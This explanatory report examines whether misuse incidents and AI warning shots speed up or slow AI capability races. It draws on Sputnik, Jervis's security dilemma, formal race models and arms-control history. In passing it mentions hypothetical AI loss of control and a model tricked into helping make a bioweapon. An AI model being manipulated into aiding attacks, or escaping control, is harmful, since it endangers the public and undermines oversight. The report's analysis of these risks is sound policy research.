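# How misuse incidents can speed up capability races instead of slowing them

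## Two expectations about what follows an attack

When somebody uses a technology to do serious harm, governments and companies can limit who may develop or use it, or they can spend more on it to defend themselves. Many people who worry about AI expect a disaster to slow its development, but some past scares have sped up work on a technology.

Sputnik is the best known of these. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. The satellite was harmless, but the rocket that launched it was a modified R-7, an intercontinental missile that, according to NASA, had first flown successfully six weeks earlier. According to the presidential history *Eisenhower for Our Time*, most of those who were alarmed feared that a rocket able to orbit a satellite could also drop a nuclear warhead on the United States. Critics in Congress demanded more missiles and satellites,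 sooner. Within a year the country had a larger defence budget, a space agency and a new programme of federal funding for science teaching.

Many people who work on AI safety hope that a *warning shot*, a limited harmful event or near miss, would make people take a larger danger seriously. They expect an AI disaster to slow development by frightening the public and leading governments to restrain the companies. The rival expectation is that a disaster would speed up development, as Sputnik sped up the space race.

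### The hope for a warning shot and its critics

The hopeful view has precedents, including Chernobyl and civil aviation. Every plane crash sets off a long investigation, and fatal accidents in the United States now happen less than once in twenty million flight hours. That figure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who doubt that AI will follow the same path. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they advise against waiting for a warning shot. Their doubts carry some extra weight because they want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and a warning shot that worked would help their cause.

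Their main argument is that a superintelligent system that turned on humanity would not fail halfway, so any disaster that leaves people around to learn from it will come from a much weaker system, and people will learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, the AI companies could reply that the danger had been AI in the wrong hands all along, and that "it's imperative that you let us rush ahead" with AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that the model had been too stupid to notice, and offer a smarter one.

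The companies' lines in this story are invented, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a real precedent, COVID. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about lab leaks and about gain-of-function research, in which researchers make viruses more lethal or more infectious. Researchers still disagree over whether a leak started the pandemic. Even the possibility might have been enough for a worldwide ban on the riskiest experiments. But in August 2025 such research continued largely unhindered, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

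They also give an example that points the other way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. A small AI disaster could likewise lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials who favoured one were already in place. The response would then depend more on what people had prepared than on the nature of the disaster.

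A disaster leads to restraint only if it comes early enough, people notice it and connect it with AI, and somebody has a workable policy ready. People also have to turn against further AI development. This last condition is the doubtful one when there is an attacker, because the attacker is an obvious target for people's anger, and the technology that did the damage may also be the best protection available.

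### Incidents and responses

That problem is more serious for some kinds of events than for others. A *misuse incident* is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, such as the mailing of anthrax spores to American senators and newsrooms in 2001. An *accident* is harm that nobody intended. The 1967 fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch rehearsal was an accident, and so is harm that an AI system causes when its operators did not direct it to. A *capability demonstration* is public evidence that a technology could do serious harm, before it has done any. Sputnik was a capability demonstration, so it is limited as evidence about what follows an attack.

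After the Apollo fire, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes and changed the spacecraft. Unlike that fire, a misuse incident or a demonstration by a rival gives a country an enemy to arm against, so evidence about how countries learn from accidents does not easily apply to either.

This report distinguishes two kinds of response to an attack. A *restriction* is a rule or decision that limits who may develop, hold, release or export a technology. A *defensive build-up* is new spending and work to protect against further attacks. It can include *protective measures*, such as software patches or vaccine stockpiles, which add little to anyone's power to attack. It can also include *capability build-up*, which is growth of the dangerous capability itself in the name of defence.

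After its computers are hacked, a government can patch the flaw that let the hackers in. Attackers may study the patch to work out what the flaw was, but this helps them only against machines whose owners have not installed it. The government can also tell its intelligence agency to collect more exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in other people's software. It can describe both responses as cyber defence and pay for both from the same budget line, but the second gives it more weapons, which it may use or thieves may steal. Only this second response, a capability build-up, directly contributes to a *capability race*, in which each side develops a technology faster because it fears that others will get ahead. A jump in "defence" spending after an attack is therefore weak evidence of a race until one knows what the money bought.

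The two are often hard to separate because the technology is *dual-use*, meaning it can serve both attack and defence, or both harm and ordinary benefit. The R-7 rocket, for example, carried satellites and could also carry warheads. A *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, may find software flaws both for people who want to fix them and for people who want to break in. Developers can try to favour defenders through *staged access*, giving the model to a selected group of them before releasing it more widely. How much this helps depends on the *diffusion lag*, the time between the first developer reaching a capability and attackers obtaining it.

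### Jervis's security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of how a race can grow out of purely defensive motives. A householder who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended. In a *security dilemma* like this, the steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond in kind.

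How severe the dilemma becomes depends partly on the *offense-defense balance*, or how easy it is to attack compared with defending, given the technology both sides have. Jervis broke this into two questions. The first, which bears on arms races, is whether it costs more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on forces that could attack. The second, which bears on whether a crisis turns into a war, is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces already in hand.

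Suppose each side can offset a dollar of its rival's new arms spending with fifty cents of its own. If one side spends an extra dollar, the other replies with fifty cents, the first answers with twenty-five, and so on, for a total approaching two dollars. If offsetting a dollar takes $1.50 instead, each reply is larger than the one before. In general, when offsetting a dollar costs *k* dollars, total spending approaches 1/(1 − *k*) dollars if *k* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise.

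The other thing is whether anyone can tell defensive means from offensive ones. Land-based missiles could retaliate after an attack or destroy the enemy's missiles before one, so a rival who counted them learned little about what their owner wanted. Stronger silos and warning systems only protected. Jervis put the two variables together into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
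|---|---|---|
| **Defensive means look like offensive ones** | "Doubly dangerous": arms races likely, strong reasons to strike first | The dilemma exists but is milder, and peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
| **Defensive means look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; buying offensive arms gives warning | "Doubly stable" |

In the worst of these, a state that wants only to keep what it has must buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and attacking is the best way to protect itself. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close. Its leaders wrongly believed that attack had the advantage, and this belief was enough to drive the arms races before trenches and machine guns stopped their armies. Incidents matter here because a successful attack gives states new information about how vulnerable everyone is, and in Jervis's account the fear of being exploited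 drives the dilemma most strongly.

Jervis developed the theory for states, and a ransomware gang does not feel less safe because a hospital has bought better software. The dilemma arises when other governments or companies see the victim's build-up and feel that they must match it. Protective measures do not always reassure others, either. Jervis counted the defence of cities against nuclear attack as predominantly offensive, because a state whose population is out of reach can threaten others more freely. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model of arming and war to challenge the assumption that a greater advantage for attackers always leaves states worse off.

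### Four questions, and Sputnik as a first case

Asking the same questions about each case makes the cases easier to compare. What did governments or companies restrict, and for how long? What did they fund? Did the dangerous capability itself grow or spread? What would probably have happened without the incident?

After Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union restricted very little. Early in 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, that both countries use outer space only for peaceful purposes, as Time reported. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that the Americans "want to prohibit that which they do not possess". Eisenhower quoted this back and pointed out that the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly while it still had one. A treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit came only in 1967, and it did not restrict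 missiles.

The funding came much faster. *Eisenhower for Our Time* puts the rise in the defence budget at about $2 billion, although Democratic claims of a "missile gap" and an alarming report from a committee Eisenhower had appointed six months before the launch also contributed to the increase. The Pentagon set up its Advanced Research Projects Agency in February 1958. NASA opened that October with a budget of about $340 million and, by its own account, 8,240 staff, of whom 8,000 came from an older aeronautics agency. By 1966, with the race to the Moon under way, NASA received 4.4% of the federal budget, according to the magazine Distillations.

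The dangerous capability, American missile power, did grow, but it had already been growing quickly. Yearly spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. A good part of the new money went to teachers, students and basic research, which don't provide a defense against missiles or produce new ones quickly.

The last question is the hardest, because much of the response was under way before the launch. Sputnik seems to have changed its pace much more than its direction. The American satellite programme was already two years old. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center records that a Senate clerk suggested promoting an education bill as a defence measure to improve its chances, and its sponsors then renamed it the National Defense Education Act. In *The National Science Foundation*, a history of the agency that funds much of America's basic research, Mazuzan writes that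 Sputnik "merely" pushed the government faster along a course on university laboratories that the agency had already recommended. But the NSF's figures show a large acceleration. Its funding rose 28% in fiscal 1958, a year that began before the launch, then 168% in 1959 and 19% the year after.

It also matters who pushed for a response to Sputnik. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, cited in *Eisenhower for Our Time*, argues that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis with help from the defence industry and scientists who saw a chance of grants. According to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*, Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite posed "no additional threat to the United States". He had good reason to be calm, because photographs from secret U-2 spy flights showed that Soviet missiles were much less advanced than his critics claimed. But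 he would not reveal the flights, and in the end he accepted spending that he thought unnecessary. This is close to the pattern Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which people with plans seize on an event.

A security dilemma alone does not explain all this. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being stunned by Jervis's later argument that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. The two sides had other reasons to compete.

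### What the evidence can show

Historical cases such as Sputnik show how governments acted under real pressure, but there are few of them, people remember the ones that were followed by something large, and nobody can observe what would have happened in 1957 without the satellite. Formal models avoid these problems. Researchers can use them to prove whether news of danger speeds up or slows down competitors with given goals and information, but actual companies and governments may not resemble those competitors.

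Survey experiments come closer to showing what would have happened without an incident, because researchers can describe it to one group of people and not to another. But they record what people say a few minutes later, not what a legislature does in the following year. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are the most direct evidence, but their effects are also the hardest to isolate. Spending on AI was already climbing steeply before any of them, so a rise afterwards is weak evidence that they caused it, and many of the responses are too new to know whether they will last.

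## Formal models of how news of danger changes a race

In the most pessimistic of the formal models, a warning shot that only shows a disaster would be worse than people had thought does not slow a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two sides competing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the mental work that people do. Tan, who works in finance, adapted a method for deciding when companies should make risky investments that they cannot undo. Tan argues that the usual advice, to wait if a mistake would be very expensive, fails when the mistake would ruin everybody, including those who waited.

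### Why a shared disaster drops out of Tan's model

The side that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Deploying costs the leader *I*. With probability π the system is safe and creates something worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise the system is unsafe and each side suffers a loss of *D*. On average, then, the two sides can expect:

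- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A side prefers to lead when the upper line is larger. The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it makes no difference to the comparison. Setting the lines equal and solving for *V* gives the value at which going first becomes worthwhile:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

If the technology becomes more valuable as it improves, a lower threshold means earlier deployment.

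Suppose deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing, and the system has an 80% chance of being safe. The threshold is then 10/0.8, or 12.5, whether each side would lose 20 or 50 in a disaster.

The leader may deploy even when it expects to lose by doing so. Deploying is better than nobody deploying only if *V* is above 17.5 when *D* is 20, or above 25 when *D* is 50. When *V* is between 12.5 and that threshold, each side would prefer that nobody deployed, but would rather lead than follow. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger *D* raises the top of the range but leaves the bottom at 12.5. So when the systems are equally safe, a bigger potential disaster makes racing a worse choice but doesn't speed up the race.

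### Trusting oneself more than one's rival

It does get faster if a side thinks that its own system is safer than its rival's. Following then means a higher chance of disaster as well as losing the prize. When the follower gets no share, this adds *D*(π_self − π_rival) to the advantage of leading. Tan calls the extra term the "saviour premium", and it lowers the threshold to:

*V* = (*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

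If the side's own chance of safety stays at 80% and its rival's is 60%, a *D* of 20 gives a premium of 4 and lowers the threshold from 12.5 to 7.5. A *D* of 50 gives a premium of 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment and lowers the threshold to zero. The side would then deploy a system of no value just to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Greater fear of a disaster therefore makes the side deploy sooner. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, although at most one can be right.

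People who work on AI safety have made a similar argument informally. A developer that worries mostly about misuse and thinks it is more responsible than its competitors has a reason to race, because it would rather control the technology than leave it to them. A developer that worries mostly about accidents and doubts that anyone will soon learn to prevent them has little to gain from winning, since its own system could also go wrong. The two could agree on outside audits and on making models hard to trick, but still disagree about how fast to develop AI. Tan cites public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as signs that developers reason this way.

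### What people learn from a disaster

Tan concludes that a warning shot will not slow the race by itself, and will speed it up if the sides trust themselves more than each other. This conclusion depends on the warning shot changing only estimates of *D*, the size of a possible disaster. But a real disaster would probably also change estimates of π, because a system that many had thought safe would have failed. If both sides lower their estimate from 80% to 50%, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 20 and the race slows.

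It also matters whose system failed. In the table, the follower again gets nothing and deployment costs 10.

| What a side believes | Own system safe | Rival's system safe | Loss in a disaster (*D*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems are equally safe | 80% | 80% | 20 | 12.5 |
| The same, but a disaster would be worse | 80% | 80% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Both systems are less safe than it thought | 50% | 50% | 20 | 20 |
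| Its own system is safer | 80% | 60% | 20 | 7.5 |
| The same, after a failure of the rival's system | 80% | 40% | 20 | 2.5 |
| The same, after a failure of its own system | 60% | 60% | 20 | 16.7 |

A company that sees a competitor's system fail may therefore speed up, while the same failure in its own system would slow it down. Under Tan's formula, warning shots can still slow a race, provided they make people doubt their own systems.

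### When the harm comes from an attacker

In Tan's model, *D* is the harm done by a deployed unsafe system, which is closer to an accident than to misuse. One of Tan's examples of a possible warning shot is a misuse incident in which attackers use openly available models to make new pathogens. Tan treats it as further evidence about *D*, but people could draw a quite different lesson from such an attack.

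If a rival government uses AI to shut down a country's power grid, the country may conclude that being behind is dangerous. Tan does not model this, but the model can include it with one more term, a loss *H* that the follower suffers when the leader's system works. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the threshold becomes *I*/π − *H*. A loss of 5 lowers it from 12.5 to 7.5, and a loss of 12.5 lowers it to zero. This loss does not cancel, because the leader does not suffer it. The attack might also convince both sides that the technology is worth more than they had thought, which would leave the threshold unchanged but might raise *V* above it.

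The effect of an attack in this model depends less on how much harm it does than on who bears the harm, which makes an attack by criminals harder to classify. If they would do equal damage to the leader and the follower, the damage cancels out, just as *D* does. If the leader could use its better system to protect itself, being behind becomes worse and the race speeds up. But if the criminals steal or trick the leader's system, and the leader has to pay for the damage they do with it, leading becomes less attractive and the race slows down.

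Tan's first proposed remedy, which uses the same fact, is for a regulator to make the leader alone liable for unsafe deployment, with the money set aside beforehand. The liability has to be 2*D* to make the leader as careful as the two sides together would want, because each side loses *D* in a disaster. In the example with *D* at 20, a liability of 40 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 22.5. Tan concedes that nobody could set aside twice the loss from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

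The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower gets a quarter of it, the threshold in the example doubles to 25. If the follower gets half, neither side ever gains by going first. Tan's pessimism therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything.

### Whether the other side would hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that gives up some safety. Whoever gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. This loss includes harm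 from misuse (such as new biological and cyber weapons), loss of control and conflict between great powers.

If both countries keep to the normal pace, either one can gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average by accelerating, but doing so also imposes a loss *c* on both. Restraint is stable when *c* is larger than that gain. Suppose being first is worth *A* = 100, being second is worth *B* = 20, and the slower country wins with probability *x* = 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × 80 = 20, so any loss above 20 is enough to keep both at the normal pace.

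But if the other country is already accelerating, both will incur *c* anyway. It cancels out, as *D* does in Tan's model, and accelerating is the better choice however large *c* is. Tan says the two models disagree because Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while Tan describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other is going ahead.

A real government or company is seldom sure either way. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will hold back if one does so oneself, and suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if both hold back. Tan's threshold, with equally safe systems and no prize for the follower, then becomes:

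*V* = (*I* + *q*(1 − π)*D*) / π

With *D* at 50, this is 12.5 if the rival is certain to go ahead, 18.75 if the chances are even, and 25 if the rival is certain to wait. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the deterrent is likewise *q* times *c*. In the example, a shared cost of 30 deters a country only if it thinks the chance that the other side will hold back is above two-thirds. News of a bigger disaster therefore slows a race to the extent that each side expects the other to slow down too.

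The same doubt weakens the saviour premium. A side whose system is 80% safe creates a 20% risk of disaster by deploying. Waiting exposes it to a 40% risk from its less careful rival, but only if the rival deploys. If it thinks the rival is less than 50% likely to deploy, waiting is safer, and a larger potential disaster gives it more reason to wait.

An attack might raise both the shared cost, *c*, and the value of being first. Suppose *c* starts at 15, below the 20 needed for restraint, and an attack raises it to 25. If nothing else changed, both countries would hold back. But if the attack also raises the value of being first from 100 to 140, restraint requires a *c* of 30, and both countries still accelerate.

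Other papers support the more hopeful view. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the prospect of a decisive military advantage, the usual reason for racing, also makes the race more likely to end in war or loss of control. They see the race as a problem of trust, where each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, finds that adding risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

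*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states of unequal strength that can each pause or race to build superintelligence. Racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they fear the catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it less and are nearly level. In some cases between these, mutual restraint depends on trust. In others, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. Restraint becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks, so an attack that made the technology look more useful as a weapon would make restraint harder.

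Roussel and colleagues argue that a pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which give little indication of how heads of government would weigh that fear against losing to a rival.

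### When each side chooses its own safety

In the basic version of Tan's model, the risk is the same whoever deploys first. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), each team chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capability varies at random between 0 and μ, and safety ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster otherwise.

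A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team hates losing as much as it hates a disaster. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If *e* is halved, the chance for two teams falls to zero.

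News that a disaster would be worse makes this race safer. The scale runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning, so if the distance between disaster and winning doubles while the gap between winning and losing stays the same, *e* falls by half. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster then falls from 50% to zero. The result differs from Tan's because a team here can reduce the risk by being more careful, though this lowers its chance of winning. An attack by one competitor on another would presumably raise *e*, which makes every team less careful.

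Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety.

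Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the side with the higher score usually, but not always, wins. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut back sharply on safety. Public knowledge can be more dangerous than secrecy when a small lead nearly guarantees victory and enmity is high, but it is safer when luck matters more. A capability demonstration can therefore start a race or discourage one, depending partly on how close it makes the competitors look.

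Emery-Xu and colleagues offer Sputnik as an example of a demonstration that started a race between close competitors. The United States had given its own satellite programme little urgency until then, and it launched its first satellite about four months later. They attribute the missile race of the same years to secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The model implies that this discovery should have eased the race, but by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. The case therefore supports the idea that states race when they fear they are behind more strongly than the idea that they stop when they learn they are ahead.

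Hostility may matter as much as information. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a state that trails the leader and is only moderately hostile to it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. An attack that made the trailing state bitterly hostile could remove that restraint.

### When companies can stop and watch each other

Tan's game ends as soon as somebody deploys. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that keep improving a technology until they decide to stop for good. Each improvement carries some risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. If each company can immediately see the other stop, a higher risk sets an earlier limit on the race. The shared risk does not cancel here, because a company that stops at the limit knows that its rival will see this and stop too, which ends the risk.

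This result reverses if the danger remains after companies stop developing. A company then continues until the yearly growth in its profits from further development falls below a threshold, which is the yearly increase in risk divided by the sum of its discount rate and the existing risk. Suppose that the discount rate is 10% a year and that each further year of development adds two percentage points to the yearly risk. If the existing risk is 10%, the company stops once another year would raise its profits by less than 10%. If the existing risk is 30%, it stops once another year would raise them by less than 5%. A company that could still add 8% would therefore stop if the existing risk were 10% but continue if it were 30%. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. An attack that convinced companies that dangerous tools had already spread irreversibly could therefore make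 them less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh also let each company suspect that its rival will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. In one of their numerical examples, news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average. Racing to disaster is then the only possible outcome if each company puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9%. Between about 9% and 17%, two willing companies may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Above about 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile. These figures are low because the example assumes an extremely dangerous technology, and companies would need more trust if the danger were smaller.

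*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a later paper by the same two economists, models companies that can pause and start again. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that disaster threatens only when the leading company is ahead of that research. Both companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leader slows down to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, so companies that are already racing may keep racing after news of greater danger. Restraint is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

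In both papers' models, companies have a reason to slow down because the disaster would put them out of business. But a misuse incident could kill many people and leave the companies' profits intact, or even increase demand for their products. Someone outside the race would then have to pressure them to slow down. Abraham and colleagues mention one way this could happen that they left out of their model, in which fast development causes small accidents and a public backlash stalls development.

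## Studies of crises, public opinion and official decisions

If a misuse incident leaves AI companies' profits intact, the pressure to slow down has to come from voters and governments. Political scientists have long studied when a crisis makes governments act. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is a standard work on *focusing events*, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that put a problem on the political agenda. Congress had argued over oil spill bills for about fourteen years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed one in the summer of 1990. Birkland found that earthquakes led to more sustained policy work than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it.

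John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that a policy changes when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable. Kingdon calls the short time when all three coincide a *policy window*. Officials in a crisis rarely have time to design something new, so they choose among proposals that already have backers. After an AI-enabled attack, those proposals might include both licences for frontier models and a larger budget for military AI.

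### From September 11 to Iraq

Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent the way the September 11 attacks led to the Iraq war, which shows how loosely a response can be related to the event that prompted it. From 1997, a group of American conservatives associated with a think tank, the Project for the New American Century, had argued for a more assertive foreign policy, and soon for removing Saddam Hussein. George W. Bush promised a "humble" foreign policy when he ran for president. Members of the group took senior posts in his administration, but they competed with more cautious officials such as Colin Powell, the secretary of state.

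The attacks strengthened the group's position. Fifteen of the nineteen hijackers were Saudi citizens, and none were Iraqi. But Vice President Dick Cheney feared that terrorists would use biological or nuclear weapons next, and Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. Few Americans called for an invasion until the administration began to argue for one. Congress authorised it in October 2002, before UN inspectors returned to Iraq and failed to find the weapons.

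An attack can bring one faction to power over its rivals without proving that faction right. Having a plan ready is not enough, since proposals to weaken encryption also had backers in September 2001 and failed. Some people explain the Iraq war by oil, or by America's general readiness to use force. If they are right, the September 11 attacks may have affected when the United States invaded more than which country it invaded.

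### Accidents and international agreement

A government acting alone can restrict a technology at home, but if it fears falling behind, it will want its rivals to accept the same limits. Five conditions seem to make international agreement after a crisis more likely, and comparing four well-known cases shows them most clearly.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Ozone hole, 1985 | Chernobyl, 1986 | COVID-19, from 2020 |
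|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A trusted body already exists** | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | UN Environment Programme | IAEA | World Health Organization |
| **The cause is clear** | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Disputed |
| **Harm crosses borders** | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Governments' interests align** | Little reason to cooperate | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| **A solution is ready** | For American regulators | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
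| **International result** | Voluntary safety reviews | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Two conventions within five months | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 |

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, released very little radiation, and other governments treated it as an American problem. Fallout from Chernobyl, by contrast, reached Scandinavia and Germany. The IAEA already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted and could draft treaties quickly. Preparation for the ozone treaty began long before scientists reported the ozone hole. Scientists had warned in 1974 that the chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy ozone, and the industry resisted regulation for about ten years. By the time the hole was reported, the UN had a framework for negotiations, and DuPont, a leading producer, came to support a treaty because it could profit from substitutes.

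Only the ozone treaty restricted a technology. The Chernobyl conventions require governments to report nuclear accidents and make it easier for them to help one another, but they do not limit reactors. The Pandemic Agreement deals mostly with preparation and the sharing of vaccines and virus samples, and the United States has not joined it. Counting treaties would therefore exaggerate how much restraint these crises produced.

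Governments and utilities restrained nuclear power much more at home. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, one statistical analysis linked the 1979 Three Mile Island accident to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, and countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before it. The accidents were not the only cause. American utilities had been cancelling reactors for several years before 1979 because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

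Reactors were also fairly easy to give up, because countries could burn coal or gas instead, and halting construction did not leave them open to attack. Weapons programmes were harder to give up. Five days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat and secretly continued its biological weapons programme for more than a decade. This accident was much deadlier than Three Mile Island, but the government was in an arms race and could hide the cause.

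### Restrictions after attacks and weapons tests

Hostile uses of a technology have sometimes led to limits on it, though seldom right away. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine gas at Ypres. Britain used chlorine five months later, and both sides later used deadlier gases. By the end of the war, gas had killed roughly 90,000 soldiers. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war in 1925, seven years after the fighting stopped.

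The Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development or storage, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind. German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and governments did not agree to ban the possession of chemical weapons until the 1990s. Governments first responded to the attack at Ypres by building up their own capabilities, and the first lasting limit covered only the use of gas, while armies' ability to use it kept growing.

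When Iraq attacked Iran with gas in the 1980s, Western governments learned that Iraq had bought many of the ingredients from chemical companies in their own countries. In 1985 they formed the Australia Group to coordinate export controls. The attacks also led Iran to start its own chemical weapons programme.

India demonstrated its nuclear capability in May 1974 with a test that used plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the United States had supplied its heavy water. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and seven supplier countries began to meet in London the next year. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common export rules in 1978. Pakistan had begun working on a bomb in 1972, after losing a war to India, and the test made the work more urgent. In 1974, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the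 Dutch nuclear industry, offered to help. He later brought home designs for enriching uranium, and Pakistan tested its own weapons in 1998.

In both cases, the governments that restricted exports were not the ones under the greatest threat. They lost some sales, but the rules mostly limited what other countries could buy. Iran and Pakistan, which had the most to fear, built up their own weapons programmes. If AI follows this pattern, an attack could lead the countries with frontier models to tighten their export controls while the victim and its neighbours speed up their own AI development.

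These cases don't establish that accidents bring restriction and attacks bring build-ups. The Sverdlovsk accident did not lead to restraint, and the Australia Group's restrictions followed attacks. The cases also suggest another explanation, that governments give up a technology when they have a substitute and no rival to fear. Many accidents happen to involve civilian technology, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

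To compare accidents with attacks properly, researchers would need to list every serious incident involving a set of technologies, including those that led to no government action, and record the restrictions and build-ups that followed each one. Even then, governments would have adopted many of these measures for reasons unrelated to the incident.

### Experiments on exposure to attacks

Random assignment solves part of that problem. In *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies*, Snider, Shandler and colleagues (2021) showed 1,022 Israelis fictional television reports of lethal or nonlethal cyberattacks on national infrastructure. Exposure increased support for strict cybersecurity regulation by making people feel more threatened. Those who saw a lethal attack tended to favour requiring the government to warn citizens about attacks, while those who saw a nonlethal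 one leaned more towards oversight. These results concern rules for defence and do not show whether an attack makes people want their government to collect more hacking tools.

A later experiment, with some of the same researchers, used a more vivid attack and found less. Snider, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Terrorism, Perceived Threat, and Support for Surveillance*, put 163 Israelis in a virtual railway station. For 118 of them, the arriving train derailed and exploded, and a news bulletin then reported seven deaths and blamed either hackers or a bomb. The remaining 45 saw the train arrive safely. All participants then rated, from 1 to 6, their support for security cameras and for state monitoring of private conversations on social networks.

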